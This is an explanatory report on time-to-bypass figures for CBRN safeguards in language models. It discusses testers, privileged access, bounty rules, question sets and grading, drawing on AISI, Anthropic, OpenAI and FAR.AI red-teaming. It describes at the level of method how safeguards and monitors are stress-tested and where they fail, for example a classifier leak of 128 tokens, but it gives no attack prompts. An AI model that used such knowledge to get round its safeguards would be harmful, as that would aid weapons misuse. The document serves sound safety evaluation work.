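# Measuring How Long Human Testers Take to Get Past CBRN Safeguards in Language Models

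## What a time-to-bypass claim says

Time-to-bypass measures how well an AI model's safeguards withstand people who try to get past them. It is the working time that a specified kind of tester needs to reach a specified standard of success against a specified version of a system. Developers, government institutes and outside researchers publish such figures for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, among other dangers. They worry that a large language model, the kind of text-producing system behind ChatGPT and Claude, could give an untrained person expert help.

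The published figures look contradictory at first. One outside group reports that it broke a leading model's safeguards in six hours. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 3,000 estimated hours of attacks on a system from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, without a universal bypass. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his work there, Davies (2025) likewise said that social media posts make it look easy to break a model, while some company papers make it look very hard.

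Both reports can be true, because six hours is how long it took people who got through, while 3,000 hours is the total time spent by many people who did not. The two groups may also have attacked different systems, used different test questions and set different standards for success, so a reader needs to know these details before comparing the figures.

### The layers a request passes through

A safeguard is any measure that stops a deployed model from giving harmful help. Developers of hosted models, which users reach over the internet, usually use several together. An input classifier, either a separate model or a small probe on the main model's internal activity, scores the request and can block it. If the request passes, the main model may still refuse it because of refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to turn down harmful ones. An output classifier then checks the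 answer. In the system Sharma and colleagues tested, this classifier updated its score with every token, or fragment of a word, and cut the answer off once the score crossed a threshold.

Other safeguards act on the person rather than the single request. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical developer that suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user, and then bans the account. Staff review the worst cases and report them to the authorities. Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to return under another name. The developer also retrains its models every 24 hours on newly discovered bypasses.

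Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues for stacking detectors because different detectors tend to miss different things. It also lists what a developer can do after a detector fires: end the conversation, insert an instruction that nudges the model towards refusal, or pass the question to a weaker model. The last option can mislead testers, who may receive a willing answer from the weaker model and think it came from the model under test.

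Long bypass times depend on the developer hosting the system. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, the user can remove the safeguards. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the think tank RAND, calls this "pretty trivial and low-cost" in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026).

Long bypass times are also mostly found in biology. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes biological misuse as one of the most heavily defended domains, and AISI's testers often found safeguards much easier to get past in other domains. This is partly because developers focused their effort on certain domains. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it switched on stricter protections as a precaution and aimed the deployment measures narrowly at certain CBRN tasks, and a classifier for one subject doesn't protect the others.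 AISI adds that a category with few harmless uses may be easier to defend, since the developer can block more of it without hindering legitimate users.

A more recent comparison shows the same pattern within one product line. In the tests behind *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), expert-guided attacks produced ten universal bypasses for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, they produced at least as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3. A time measured on biology questions is therefore weak evidence about the same model's safeguards in chemistry or cyber security.

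### Bypass, universal bypass and uplift

A bypass, which most sources call a jailbreak, is a way of getting a model to give content that its safeguards should block. The term covers anything from a prompt that gets one offensive sentence to a method that gets answers across a whole subject, and much of the public disagreement comes from people having different ends of that range in mind.

For CBRN weapons, testers care most about universal bypasses, which are reusable methods that work on most harmful questions in a domain. Sharma and colleagues derive this focus from what a non-expert would need. A non-expert cannot check scientific claims and needs more than general knowledge, so the answers must be reliably accurate, detailed and specific. The work also has many steps, and the model must help with the vast majority of them. A method that meets these conditions effectively removes the model's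 safeguards.

The baseline is a helpful-only model, a version of the model without refusal training, which shows how the system would have answered without safeguards. Testers put the same questions to the helpful-only and safeguarded models and compare the answers. Without that comparison, they can't tell whether a poor answer is due to the safeguards or to the model's lack of knowledge.

A bypass does not prove uplift, which is how much more likely a person is to complete a harmful task with the model than with other available resources, such as textbooks and search engines. AISI gives this warning about its own timings, which record whether a model complied but not whether the information was accurate or a novice could have used it.

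### Why testers measure time

By December 2025, AISI had found a universal bypass in every system it had tested. A test of whether a safeguard can be broken cannot rank systems that all fail it, or show whether a developer's new defences were worth building. Measuring how much effort a bypass takes can do both. AISI's experts needed ten minutes for one system and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

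Testers have to attack a system to learn how strong its safeguards are, because a reader cannot infer this from the model's capability. AISI compared models' scores on a standard science benchmark with their resistance to attacks from a public competition and found almost no relation (R² = 0.097, so capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance). AISI judged that resistance depended on how much work the developer had put into defence.

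Measuring safeguards by the effort needed to bypass them also makes sense for a policy reason. AISI expects good safeguards on the leading systems to delay misuse, which gives governments and others time to prepare. It does not expect safeguards to prevent all misuse, because the cost of building a model with any given capability keeps falling, and some developers will release such models with weak protection or none.

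FAR.AI, a research non-profit in California, uses dollars instead of hours, estimating the cost of finding a universal bypass with its automated toolkit. In FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), finding one cost $58 for the weakest of four models. FAR.AI found none for the two strongest, which it reports as a cost above $14,000. That result does not overturn AISI's record, since more effort or different attacks might still succeed. Dollar costs are easier to reproduce than hours of human work, but they leave out what a skilled person can improvise. Davies, whose team relies on human time, called it "a pretty rough metric".

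### The six parts of a claim

A statement such as "the safeguards held for nine hours" becomes meaningful once the reader knows who the testers were, what access they had, which version of the system they tested, what counted as success, what time was counted, and how many attempts failed.

The time to bypass a safeguard depends on the testers' skill, because skilled people work faster. AISI's timings come from expert red-teamers, people who attack a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer to develop a similar attack, but it has not measured this. Clymer and colleagues want the testers to be more competent on average than the novices they stand in for, so that any error in the estimate is on the side of caution.

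Testers' access can affect the time to bypass as much as their skill. A real attacker may keep trying for longer than any test can last, so *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends giving testers advantages to compensate, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or looser blocking thresholds. This is sensible, but testers with these advantages will need less time than an outsider would, and a reader who does not know about the advantages will think the system is weaker than it is.

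The version tested is easy to overlook because a product often keeps its name while its defences change. The system in the 3,000-hour test was a prototype that refused substantially more requests than Anthropic's later versions. Defences can also get stronger after a test. FAR.AI reports in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) that it found critical vulnerabilities in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 and worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to mitigate them. Once a developer has fixed such a vulnerability, a bypass time measured earlier applies only to a system that is no longer available.

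Standards of success differ in what they measure as well as in how strict they are. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a follow-up to the Anthropic study, counted an answer if it earned at least half the score of an unprotected model's answer, and testers had eight target questions to get through. FAR.AI calls a bypass universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the requests in a domain. The first threshold applies to the quality of each answer and the second to the share of requests that succeed, so the percentages alone don't show which standard is stricter.

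A time-to-bypass figure may count from the first request or from the first day of preparation, and it may cover one person's time or a whole team's. The red-teamers in *Constitutional Classifiers++* reported their own development time. Sharma and colleagues estimated hours from usage logs, which they calibrated against what participants said.

The number of failed attempts is the detail most often missing from a headline. If one tester in ten succeeds, the successful tester's time describes only the luckiest or most able of the ten. The time spent on a failed attempt is also useful, because it sets a lower limit on how long that tester would have needed.

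In an invented example, four experienced red-teamers attack the biology safeguards of one model through ordinary accounts, with a limit of 40 hours each. Success means reaching half the helpful-only model's score on at least eight of ten questions. Three succeed, after 9, 14 and 31 hours, and the fourth gives up at 40. The group announces that it broke the model in nine hours. The table changes one part at a time to show how far each can move the result.

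| Part | Change to the invented test | What the group could then announce |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | Four biology graduates who have never attacked a model | No bypass in 160 person-hours |
| Access | The developer turns off account bans and shows testers the classifier's scores | 4 hours |
| Version | The developer first blocks the method that took nine hours | 22 hours |
| Success | An answer to one question is enough | 20 minutes |
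| Clock | The fastest tester's 21 hours of preparation count too | 30 hours |
| Failed attempts | The group adds up everyone's work | 94 person-hours for three bypasses |

The last two rows need no new test because they describe the same people doing the same work. A developer with the same records could also truthfully report that an expert attacked its model for 40 hours and failed.

### From time to risk

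There are three arguments that a longer time to bypass means a safer system. First, some people who would spend a weekend on a harmful project will not spend two months on it. Second, each blocked request can leave a trace, so a person who needs hundreds of tries gives the developer more chances to notice and ban them. Third, if developing a bypass takes specialist skill, people without that skill cannot do it, however patient they are.

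Clymer and colleagues turn the deterrence strand into a calculation. Let *r* be the number of questions a novice needs answered, *Q* the number they would put to an unprotected model per day, and *E(r)* the time they lose in evading safeguards for those questions. The model then assumes

*p*(protected) at time *r/Q + E(r)* = *p*(unprotected) at time *r/Q*

where *p* is the probability that the attempt succeeds after that much time. Take a project of 60 questions at three a day. With an unprotected model it takes 20 days. If evasion costs 25 days, the same chance of success arrives on day 45, and everyone who would have given up before then drops out. To obtain the expected harm, the authors average *p* over the lengths of time that people are willing to invest, then multiply by the expected number of attempts and the damage per success. Uplift, in this model, is that expected harm minus the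 harm to be expected if the assistant did not exist. Bans enter as extra time: testers keep their accounts, but each ban they would have incurred adds to their total, by an amount that a separate team estimates by trying to get round the identity checks.

The calculation's main merit is that it makes the reasoning explicit, but it does not confirm that reasoning. The paper describes it as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and acknowledges that some of its assumptions are false, including the assumption that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. The figures for how long people would persist come from the judgement of experts on such threats, not from observation of attackers. The model also suits slow projects best, and the paper acknowledges that this kind of argument is hard to make where a handful of answers would be enough to cause serious harm.

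A more serious difficulty is that bypasses can be shared. The first person to find a universal bypass has to spend the full time, but anyone who reads about it afterwards needs very little time and no special skill. AISI's ten-minute result came from a vulnerability that was already public. Clymer and colleagues respond by having testers keep searching after release, including on forums and black markets, so that the estimate falls when bypassing becomes easier. Attackers can also switch models. FAR.AI expects a person refused by one model to try several others, in which case the most important figure is the time needed to bypass the most weakly safeguarded of the capable models they can access.

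Even a correct estimate of bypass time would cover only part of the path to an attack. Guerra describes getting information out of a model as "one small step", because the attacker must still obtain materials, build and test the agent, and release it. She considers the end-to-end risk very hard to test. For now, the link between bypass time and risk rests on plausible argument, so a developer that cites a long bypass time as evidence of low risk is relying on that argument as much as on the measurement.

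## Choosing the testers and the access they are given

Whom the organisers recruit, what they show the testers and how they pay them can each lengthen or shorten the bypass time.

Skill at attacking models and knowledge of biology or chemistry both matter when recruiting testers. A tester needs the scientific knowledge to tell a useful answer from one that only sounds right. Someone can have one without the other, as when a virology professor is a beginner at attacking models, so "expert" and "novice" mean little unless the skill is specified.

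### Five kinds of tester

Specialist red-teamers, such as AISI's, represent the skilled outsider who develops a bypass and may then publish or sell it. Their times understate how long a novice working alone would need, but they are consistent across systems because one team can test many of them. Davies said that his team needed about five hours to get past one model's safeguards on biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful categories. Since the same team attacked the same model, a difference between testers is unlikely to explain the gap. The weakness of such testers is their limited knowledge of the subject. A red-teamer who can't judge a biology answer may stop at a confident but wrong one, and the recorded time will then understate how long even an expert would need.

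Biologists and chemists who serve as testers represent trained scientists who want to build a weapon. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which describes tests of a product that can browse the web and operate a computer, treats such scientists as a second route to harm, alongside novices. Their times can be too long or too short. A biologist who has never attacked a model will be slow to get past its safeguards, but she can use a vague or partly wrong answer because she can fill the gaps herself. This shortens the measured time if testers decide for themselves when they have succeeded.

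A mixed team combines both skills and represents a small organised group. AISI used one to test OpenAI's biological safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025; CAISI is AISI's American counterpart). Mixed teams should produce the shortest times, because a gap in either skill is less likely to slow them down.

A large crowd of testers resembles the public after release, when many people try to get past the safeguards and only one has to succeed. Gray Swan, a company that runs an online arena where people compete to break models, opened GPT-5 to its participants before release. They made 28,367 attempts on ten sets of bioweapons questions and submitted 277 high-quality reports, a success rate of 0.98%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The reports contained six distinct methods. OpenAI reviewed ten examples of each and concluded that its monitor,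 which screens the model's answers, would have blocked 58 of the 60. It attributed the other two to grading errors.

A crowd can therefore make a system look strong or weak, because the typical participant fails while the fastest of several hundred may succeed sooner than any hired tester. Some participants may not be attacking at all, so Anthropic's query count excluded bounty users whose requests its classifiers rarely refused.

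Novice testers represent the kind of person that developers' risk thresholds mostly describe. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend. A novice with that much money might buy a bypass from someone more skilled, so Clymer and colleagues would give their testers the means to do the same. Novices take the longest, and many will fail within any time limit the organisers can fund, so the test may yield little more than lower bounds on the time needed.

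### The gap between expert and novice

As of October 2026, no public study appears to have timed experts and novices against the same safeguards, so AISI's expectation that novices would need far longer is plausible but untested. The indirect evidence is mixed.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices difficult biosecurity-related problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants had backgrounds outside science and engineering, and 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Participants with access to AI could switch freely between several leading models of mid-2025. Of the participants with this access, 89.6% did not indicate any difficulty getting past safeguards, and the paper concludes that current safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use in realistic situations.

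The data don't fully support that conclusion. The questions came from benchmarks, which are standard question sets for measuring ability, and a model may answer many of them without any bypass. The figure also came largely from automated analysis of what participants wrote, so a participant who met a refusal, moved to another model and never mentioned it would count as having had no difficulty. Some participants had already worked on evaluating models or writing prompts, so they were novices in biology but not in the skill most needed to bypass safeguards.

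OpenAI's novice test before the release of ChatGPT agent gave a more reassuring result. Experienced red-teamers without a biosafety background first tried out the method. Then contractors trained in engineering or in sciences other than biology spent at least a day getting used to the product and took two 60-minute quizzes, one with ChatGPT agent and one without any language model. The average score was 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it on one topic, and 36.9% with it and 37.8% without it on the other.

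OpenAI calls the exercise an imperfect proxy for real conditions but finds it somewhat reassuring. The exercise is weak evidence about bypass time, because a 60-minute quiz cannot distinguish a safeguard that delays a novice by two hours from one that delays them by two months. The study was also designed to detect only a large effect on scores.

Novices also seem to get less out of models for reasons largely unrelated to safeguards. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial in a physical laboratory, found that participants with access to models became less confident that the models were helpful between the second and eighth weeks. The paper suggests that using a model well may take more prompting skill than participants had after four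 hours of training. People who struggle to get good help from a model that answers their questions will presumably find it even harder to get help from one that refuses.

Results from a cybersecurity contest suggest that a biology novice who is good with AI may be much closer to an expert than to someone who lacks both skills. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), participants rated their own expertise in AI and in contests of this kind. Of those who claimed neither, 85% completed at most one challenge, while 91% of those who claimed high AI expertise but little contest expertise completed more than one. The comparison is only an analogy, because the challenges did not involve CBRN safeguards and people misjudge their own skill.

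Skill at attacking models also seems to vary widely from person to person. HackerOne's *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF* describes a public contest in which more than 200 people tried to break language models in a series of challenges. About 98% of active players finished the introductory task, and about 34% finished the last one, which had several steps. Roughly a third of participants solved every challenge, and many solved very little.

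With a distribution like that, the result from a small panel depends heavily on luck. Suppose a third of the available testers can break a system. A panel of three, picked at random, has a 30% chance of containing nobody who can ((2/3)³ ≈ 0.30), in which case its organisers would report that the safeguards had held. With eight testers, the chance falls to about 4%. Organisers can avoid much of this risk by first screening candidates on an older system, provided they report that they did.

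Expertise helps even when software carries out the attack. In the tests behind *AI Security Leaderboard*, expert guidance had a higher success rate than random search against every model. But none of this evidence supports a specific factor for converting an expert's time into a novice's, such as multiplying an expert's seven hours by ten.

A study measuring the gap would need four groups: people with both skills, people with neither, and a group for each skill alone. All four would attack the same version of a system, with the same questions and a time limit of weeks rather than an hour.

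### Who tested OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025

OpenAI published unusually full accounts of its testers for ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, and GPT-5, released in August. The table lists the main groups.

| Group | System | People | Hours | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teamers with PhDs relevant to biosafety | ChatGPT agent | 16 | Not given | 179 submissions, 16 above OpenAI's risk threshold |
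| Novices in biology | ChatGPT agent | 33 to 48 per quiz and condition | Two 60-minute quizzes each | No large gain in scores |
| FAR.AI | ChatGPT agent | Not given | 40 | Three partial vulnerabilities |
| Holders of biology PhDs, using the programming interface | GPT-5 | 19 | About 380 | 46 reports, 3 with specific and actionable content |
| FAR.AI | GPT-5 | Not given | 80 | No bypass of every layer with high-quality output |
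| Gray Swan participants | GPT-5 | Not given | Not given | 277 reports from 28,367 attempts |
| AISI's mixed team | Both | Not given | Not given | More than a dozen vulnerability reports |

The 16 testers of ChatGPT agent had both skills, since all had also taken part in earlier biosafety red-teaming for OpenAI. They marked 110 of their 179 submissions as unsafe and flagged the other 69 as safe but worth a second look, including 25 in which the model seemed too cautious. Only 16 submissions exceeded OpenAI's threshold, and when OpenAI reviewed those 16, it found that some contained only content it allows. So even testers with both skills often disagreed with the developer about what counted as a success.

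OpenAI ran three biological testing campaigns for GPT-5. In the first, people who held or were working towards a PhD compared GPT-5 with an older model, o3, and judged GPT-5 safer in 60% of comparisons. In the second, testers worked with one model at a time and tried to get the most complete answers they could to ten sets of questions. OpenAI did not publish how long testers took in either campaign.

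In the third campaign, 19 biologists worked an average of about 20 hours each over ten days. Half had substantial experience red-teaming OpenAI's earlier models, and OpenAI chose the other half for their background in computational biology. OpenAI divides the total of 380 hours by 46 reports to get about 8.2 hours per report. Counting only the three actionable reports raises the figure to about 127 hours. OpenAI judged that its monitor would have blocked even those three.

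The testers also shared their discoveries in a chat channel and built on each other's work. That probably made the group faster than 19 people working independently, so 8.2 hours is not an estimate of how long one person working alone would need.

OpenAI's total for all this work is unclear. In September 2025, OpenAI described the testing of its biological safeguards as including more than 5,000 hours "across three different safeguards testing campaigns". The GPT-5 system card, however, gives more than 5,000 hours, from over 400 external testers, as the total for all external red-teaming of that model, including work on planning violent attacks and on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. OpenAI's published hours for biology alone come to about 500, with 380 from the biologists and 120 from FAR.AI. The true figure is higher because the other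 groups worked for an unknown time, but 5,000 hours is not a reliable figure for the time spent on biology.

Press coverage can confuse the groups further. VentureBeat, a technology news site, wrote that OpenAI gave 16 PhD security researchers 40 hours with ChatGPT agent and that the team discovered seven universal exploits. The 16 were the biosafety specialists, FAR.AI did the 40 hours of testing, and AISI found the seven attacks over four rounds of testing and repair. It would be a mistake to divide 40 by seven and conclude that each bypass took about six hours, because the hours and the attacks came from different groups.

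### How privileged access shortens the time

AISI began attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued through both releases. OpenAI gave it several things that no ordinary user has.

AISI tested prototypes of the safeguards, so it could start before the system was finished. Unfinished safeguards tend to have more gaps, so testers are likely to get past them quickly. OpenAI wanted to find those gaps in time to close them before release.

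OpenAI also supplied helpful-only variants of its models so that testers don't waste hours trying to extract knowledge the models lack. Testers can also use these variants to study the monitor without first overcoming the model's refusals, which helps the developer distinguish weaknesses in the monitor from weaknesses in the model's training.

AISI knew from the internal policy guidance which content OpenAI permits and which it forbids. An outsider has to learn this by trial and error, and may spend a day extracting something that OpenAI would have allowed anyway. Testers who know the policy send the developer fewer reports about permitted content.

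AISI could also read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitor, a language model that reasons in text before deciding whether a user may see an answer. AISI could see why the system blocked a message, so it learned more from each failure than an ordinary user, who learns at most that it was blocked. The reasoning also helps OpenAI's engineers work out what the monitor misinterpreted.

Finally, OpenAI switched off account bans and selected other safeguards. Without the bans, AISI's testers could keep working where an attacker would have had to open a new account, perhaps under another name. Turning off one layer at a time also lets a developer see how much each layer contributes, which is hard to do when all of them are running.

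OpenAI acknowledges that real attackers would not have these resources and conditions, so AISI could find failures that malicious users would have much more trouble finding. It does not estimate the difference in hours. Towards the end of the work, AISI could still find universal attacks on the full system, but developing them took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI mainly argues that an attacker would probably have lost the account if bans had been switched on.

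A small exercise supports this. During the red-teaming of ChatGPT agent, OpenAI sent two days of the testers' traffic through its normal enforcement process, and its staff reviewed and banned the accounts of all the active testers. However, the testers had little reason to hide their activity, while a careful attacker would try to. OpenAI does not say how long a banned tester would have needed to regain access.

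Clymer and colleagues propose a time penalty in place of real bans. This keeps testing both efficient and realistic, because testers who know that each ban will count against them still have a reason to be discreet. The same approach could work for other kinds of access. A developer could give one group the monitor's reasoning and withhold it from a similar group, and the difference between their times would show how much time the access saved. Without such a comparison, the time taken by testers with privileged access is best treated as a low estimate of the time an equally skilled outsider would need.

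### What testers and their employers stand to gain

Bounties reward a result, so testers have a reason to work hard until they reach it and little reason to continue afterwards. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) asked for a single prompt that would get ChatGPT agent to answer all ten of its questions. Another programme required answers to five questions, according to heise online's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*. A winning entry shows that someone met the requirement, but not whether they could have gone much further with another hour's work. A tester who already has a bypass may also hold it back until a bounty opens, in which case the reported time may leave out most of the effort.

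Both programmes sought people with experience in AI red-teaming, security or the relevant science, so neither can show how a novice would fare.

Hourly pay has the opposite weakness, since it gives testers no reason to hurry. Most participants in Zhang and colleagues' written tasks were staff paid by the hour, with no performance bonus. Zhang and colleagues cite this as a reason to trust that participants did not cheat, but it also means that participants earned nothing extra by working hard to get past a refusal. Clymer and colleagues would instead pay testers large sums for evading the safeguards as a real attacker would have to, including by avoiding a ban. They would also exclude anyone with another stake in the outcome, such as shares in the developer.

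Organisations can also have an interest in the result. A firm that sells security services gains attention if testers get past the safeguards quickly, while a developer benefits if they take a long time. Either can favour the result it wants through its choice of testers, access and stopping point, without falsifying anything. Google DeepMind, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, recommends keeping red-teamers apart from the people who build the defences, so that the two groups don't share blind spots. This separation also reduces the conflict of interest, although an internal team still works for the company whose product it is judging.

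A government institute has no product to sell, but it depends on developers for the kind of access OpenAI gave AISI, which could make it reluctant to embarrass them. AISI has publicly reported finding a universal bypass in every system it tested, which offers some reassurance.

### What to disclose about the testers

A published time should come with enough detail for a reader to judge whom the testers stand for:

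- how many people took part, including those who found nothing;
- their experience in attacking models and their training in the subject, stated separately;
- how the organisers selected them, and whether they had tested earlier versions of the same system;
- whether they worked alone or shared what they found;
- everything they could see or switch off that an ordinary user cannot, and how many bans they would have incurred;
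- who paid them, for what, and at what point the reward stopped;
- any financial interest that they or their employer had in the result, and who decided what to publish.

Few published tests report anything close to this much detail. Microsoft's red team, for example, found that tailored attacks on GPT-5 over several messages occasionally succeeded but took "a high degree of effort", which could mean an afternoon of work or a month. OpenAI describes its campaign with the 19 biologists in much more detail. It gives their number, training and previous experience, the length of the test, the total hours and the fact that they worked together, but not how it paid them or whether bans applied. It also doesn't separate the results of the experienced red-teamers from those of the computational biologists, so a reader can't tell which group produced the three actionable reports.

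## Deciding what counts as a bypass

The clock stops when a tester succeeds, so the measured time depends heavily on how success is defined. Before testing starts, the organisers have to decide which questions testers must get the model to answer and how many, how complete each answer must be, who grades the answers, and whether a method has to work more than once.

The best-documented case is the bug bounty behind the 3,000-hour figure, a programme that paid outsiders for working bypasses. Anthropic ran it through HackerOne, and Sharma and colleagues published the rules, grading instructions and results in January 2025. About 800 people applied. Anthropic used one of its models to score their written answers for effort, skill and ethics, and invited 405 people, ranging from newcomers to full-time bug hunters. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 requests and triggered the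 classifiers at least three times.

Participants attacked a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with classifiers on its inputs and outputs, and Anthropic told them how the system was built. They tried to get it to answer ten CBRN questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of the ten questions it answered. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high as an average answer from the helpful-only model. For most of the programme, participants learned which of their answers had passed and could resubmit once. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total.

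The classifiers were strict enough to refuse about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. No definition of a bypass accounts for these refusals, and a system that refused every request would pass any test that measures only bypasses. Reports should therefore give the false-positive rate alongside any bypass time.

### Which questions to ask

A question belongs in the test only if the safeguards block it when someone asks it plainly. AISI found that protection could be uneven within a single category of misuse, and that some systems answered certain malicious requests without any bypass. Organisers can identify questions that need no bypass by putting every candidate question to the system unaltered before the test, as FAR.AI did for *AI Security Leaderboard*.

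In *ClearHarm*, a question set from FAR.AI, Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) identify two other faults in commonly used question sets. Some questions ask for things that certain developers permit, such as medical advice or arguments for extreme political opinions, so a model that answers them may be following its developer's policy. Other questions are dual-use, meaning that a legitimate question would get much the same information. In one example about online abuse, taken from an older set, deleting the one word that reveals the bad intent leaves an ordinary programming request. ChatGPT answered that request in detail, and the answer would have served the original purpose.

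With dual-use questions, a tester can seem to defeat the safeguards in minutes by rewording, even though the safeguards worked as the developer intended. ClearHarm therefore uses "single-use" questions, whose answers are useful only for causing harm, so a model should refuse them however they are phrased. It contains 179 questions on biological, chemical, nuclear, conventional and cyber weapons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggested the categories and wrote the questions, using the same mix of sentence forms in each category so that grammar would not distort comparisons. In internal tests, many bypasses that had looked very effective on older question sets were much less effective on ClearHarm, though the announcement gives no figures.

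Specialists are needed to judge whether a question has no legitimate use, and a language model's opinion is a weak substitute. For half of the questions in its later leaderboard, FAR.AI had two outside experts rate each one on whether it made scientific sense, whether the harm went beyond ordinary dual-use concerns, and whether someone could make it sound harmless without changing what it asked for. Experts agreed less on chemistry and explosives than on the other subjects, because many of the relevant procedures also have industrial or educational uses. Bypass times for chemistry are therefore easier to dispute than those for biology.

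Even well-chosen questions differ in difficulty. In Anthropic's bounty, only four reports succeeded on the hardest of the ten questions, while more than 30 succeeded on the easiest. A universal bypass had to answer all ten, so at most four reports could have qualified, and replacing the hardest question could have changed the result. Some of the difference may also come from the grading, since a rubric that lists exact figures is harder to satisfy than one that lists general steps.

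Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a malicious person would need answered to get real help. That is a better basis than difficulty, but a single question could still decide the outcome, because the organisers will rarely know beforehand which one will be hardest. Publishing the number of successes for each question, as Anthropic did, at least lets readers check whether this happened.

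### How many questions a method must answer

In an invented example, one red-teamer works on ten questions and keeps a log. The middle column shows the number of questions answered with her best single method, and the right-hand column shows the number answered so far by any method.

| Hours worked | Best single method | All methods together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 12 | 6 | 10 |
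| 20 | 8 | 10 |
| 33 | 10 | 10 |

The tester could truthfully report any of four times, depending on what counts as a bypass. She took half an hour to get an answer to one question and 12 hours to get answers to all ten using several methods. After 20 hours she had a single method that worked on more than three quarters of the questions, and after 33 hours she had one that worked on all of them.

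The universal time is much longer than the single-question time, partly because it depends on the hardest question rather than the easiest. A change that gets one more question answered can also make the method fail on another where it used to work, so a tester can't simply add up her successes. The gap between the two times depends on the questions and the system, so no fixed ratio converts one into the other.

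OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered different rewards for two of these outcomes: $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer all ten questions, and $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answers with several prompts. The single prompt had to work in a new chat without triggering moderation. A patient attacker could use several methods, although each one takes more work, so Sharma and colleagues also pooled each participant's reports.

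OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which opened in April 2026, asked for five answers instead of ten and again offered $25,000 for a single prompt. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a continuing private programme and doubled the reward. Fewer questions make a universal standard easier to meet if nothing else changes. A method with an independent 80% chance on each question would answer all ten about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰) and all five about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). The five questions may be harder than the ten were, but outsiders can't check because participants sign confidentiality agreements covering the prompts and findings.

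Anthropic's results depend heavily on how many questions a method must work on. Anthropic set aside 28 of the 113 reports participants submitted because they did not apply, concerned the wrong subject or had been replaced by a resubmission. None of the reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail a helpful-only model gives, so Anthropic concluded that nobody had found a universal bypass. Nine contained answers to more than six, and would have counted as universal bypasses if the rules had required only seven. Anthropic's requirement that a method work on "the vast majority" of questions leaves unclear whether seven is enough.

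One other report initially appeared to succeed completely. Anthropic traced it to a deployment mistake that let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer. Anthropic did not count the report because the classifier itself had worked. That is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but the report should count towards a claim about how long the whole system withstood attack, since a real attacker would have benefited from the same mistake.

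The choice between a narrow and a universal standard can have serious consequences, as a cybersecurity dispute showed in June 2026. On 12 June the US government placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time, and on 30 June it announced that the government had lifted the controls.

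In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Anthropic said it understood that the government was acting on a bypass of Fable 5. It said that the method was narrow and had exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find, and that thousands of hours of testing had produced no universal bypass. It argued that withdrawing models over narrow bypasses would stop almost all new releases. Anthropic also said that the government's letter did not give details of its concern, so the statement cannot show whether the government used a stricter definition of a bypass or had other evidence.

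In July, Anthropic published a draft severity scale for cybersecurity bypasses that has no single pass mark. It scores how many kinds of task a method works on separately from how far the method takes an attacker beyond existing tools. It also scores how easily someone could find and use the method. CBRN tests could also score breadth and added capability separately. A method that gets one critical answer may be more dangerous than one that gets textbook material on every question, but it would rank lower on a count of questions answered.

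### How complete each answer must be

The loosest standard counts any answer that is not a refusal as a bypass. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) separately measures whether the answer is correct, using the same model before refusal training as the baseline. A tester who stops at the first non-refusal will record a short time, even though the answer may be worthless.

Anthropic's bounty compared each answer with what an unprotected model would have written. The grading worked as follows:

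1. A helpful-only model answered each of the ten questions several times.
2. A language model listed the specific points in each answer and merged the lists into a rubric. It kept points that recurred across answers and left out common harmless terms, most safety advice and words from the question itself, so that a refusal repeating the question would earn nothing.
3. If a submitted answer was in another language or in disguised form, a model converted it into plain English without adding or correcting anything.
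4. A grading model marked each point in the rubric as present or absent and added up the points present.
5. The graders compared this score with the average score of the helpful-only answers. Half the average was enough to pass.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rubric has 16 points and the helpful-only answers contain 12 of them on average. The pass mark is then six, and an answer with seven points passes. The stricter standard requires as much detail as the helpful-only model gives, so the same answer falls five points short.

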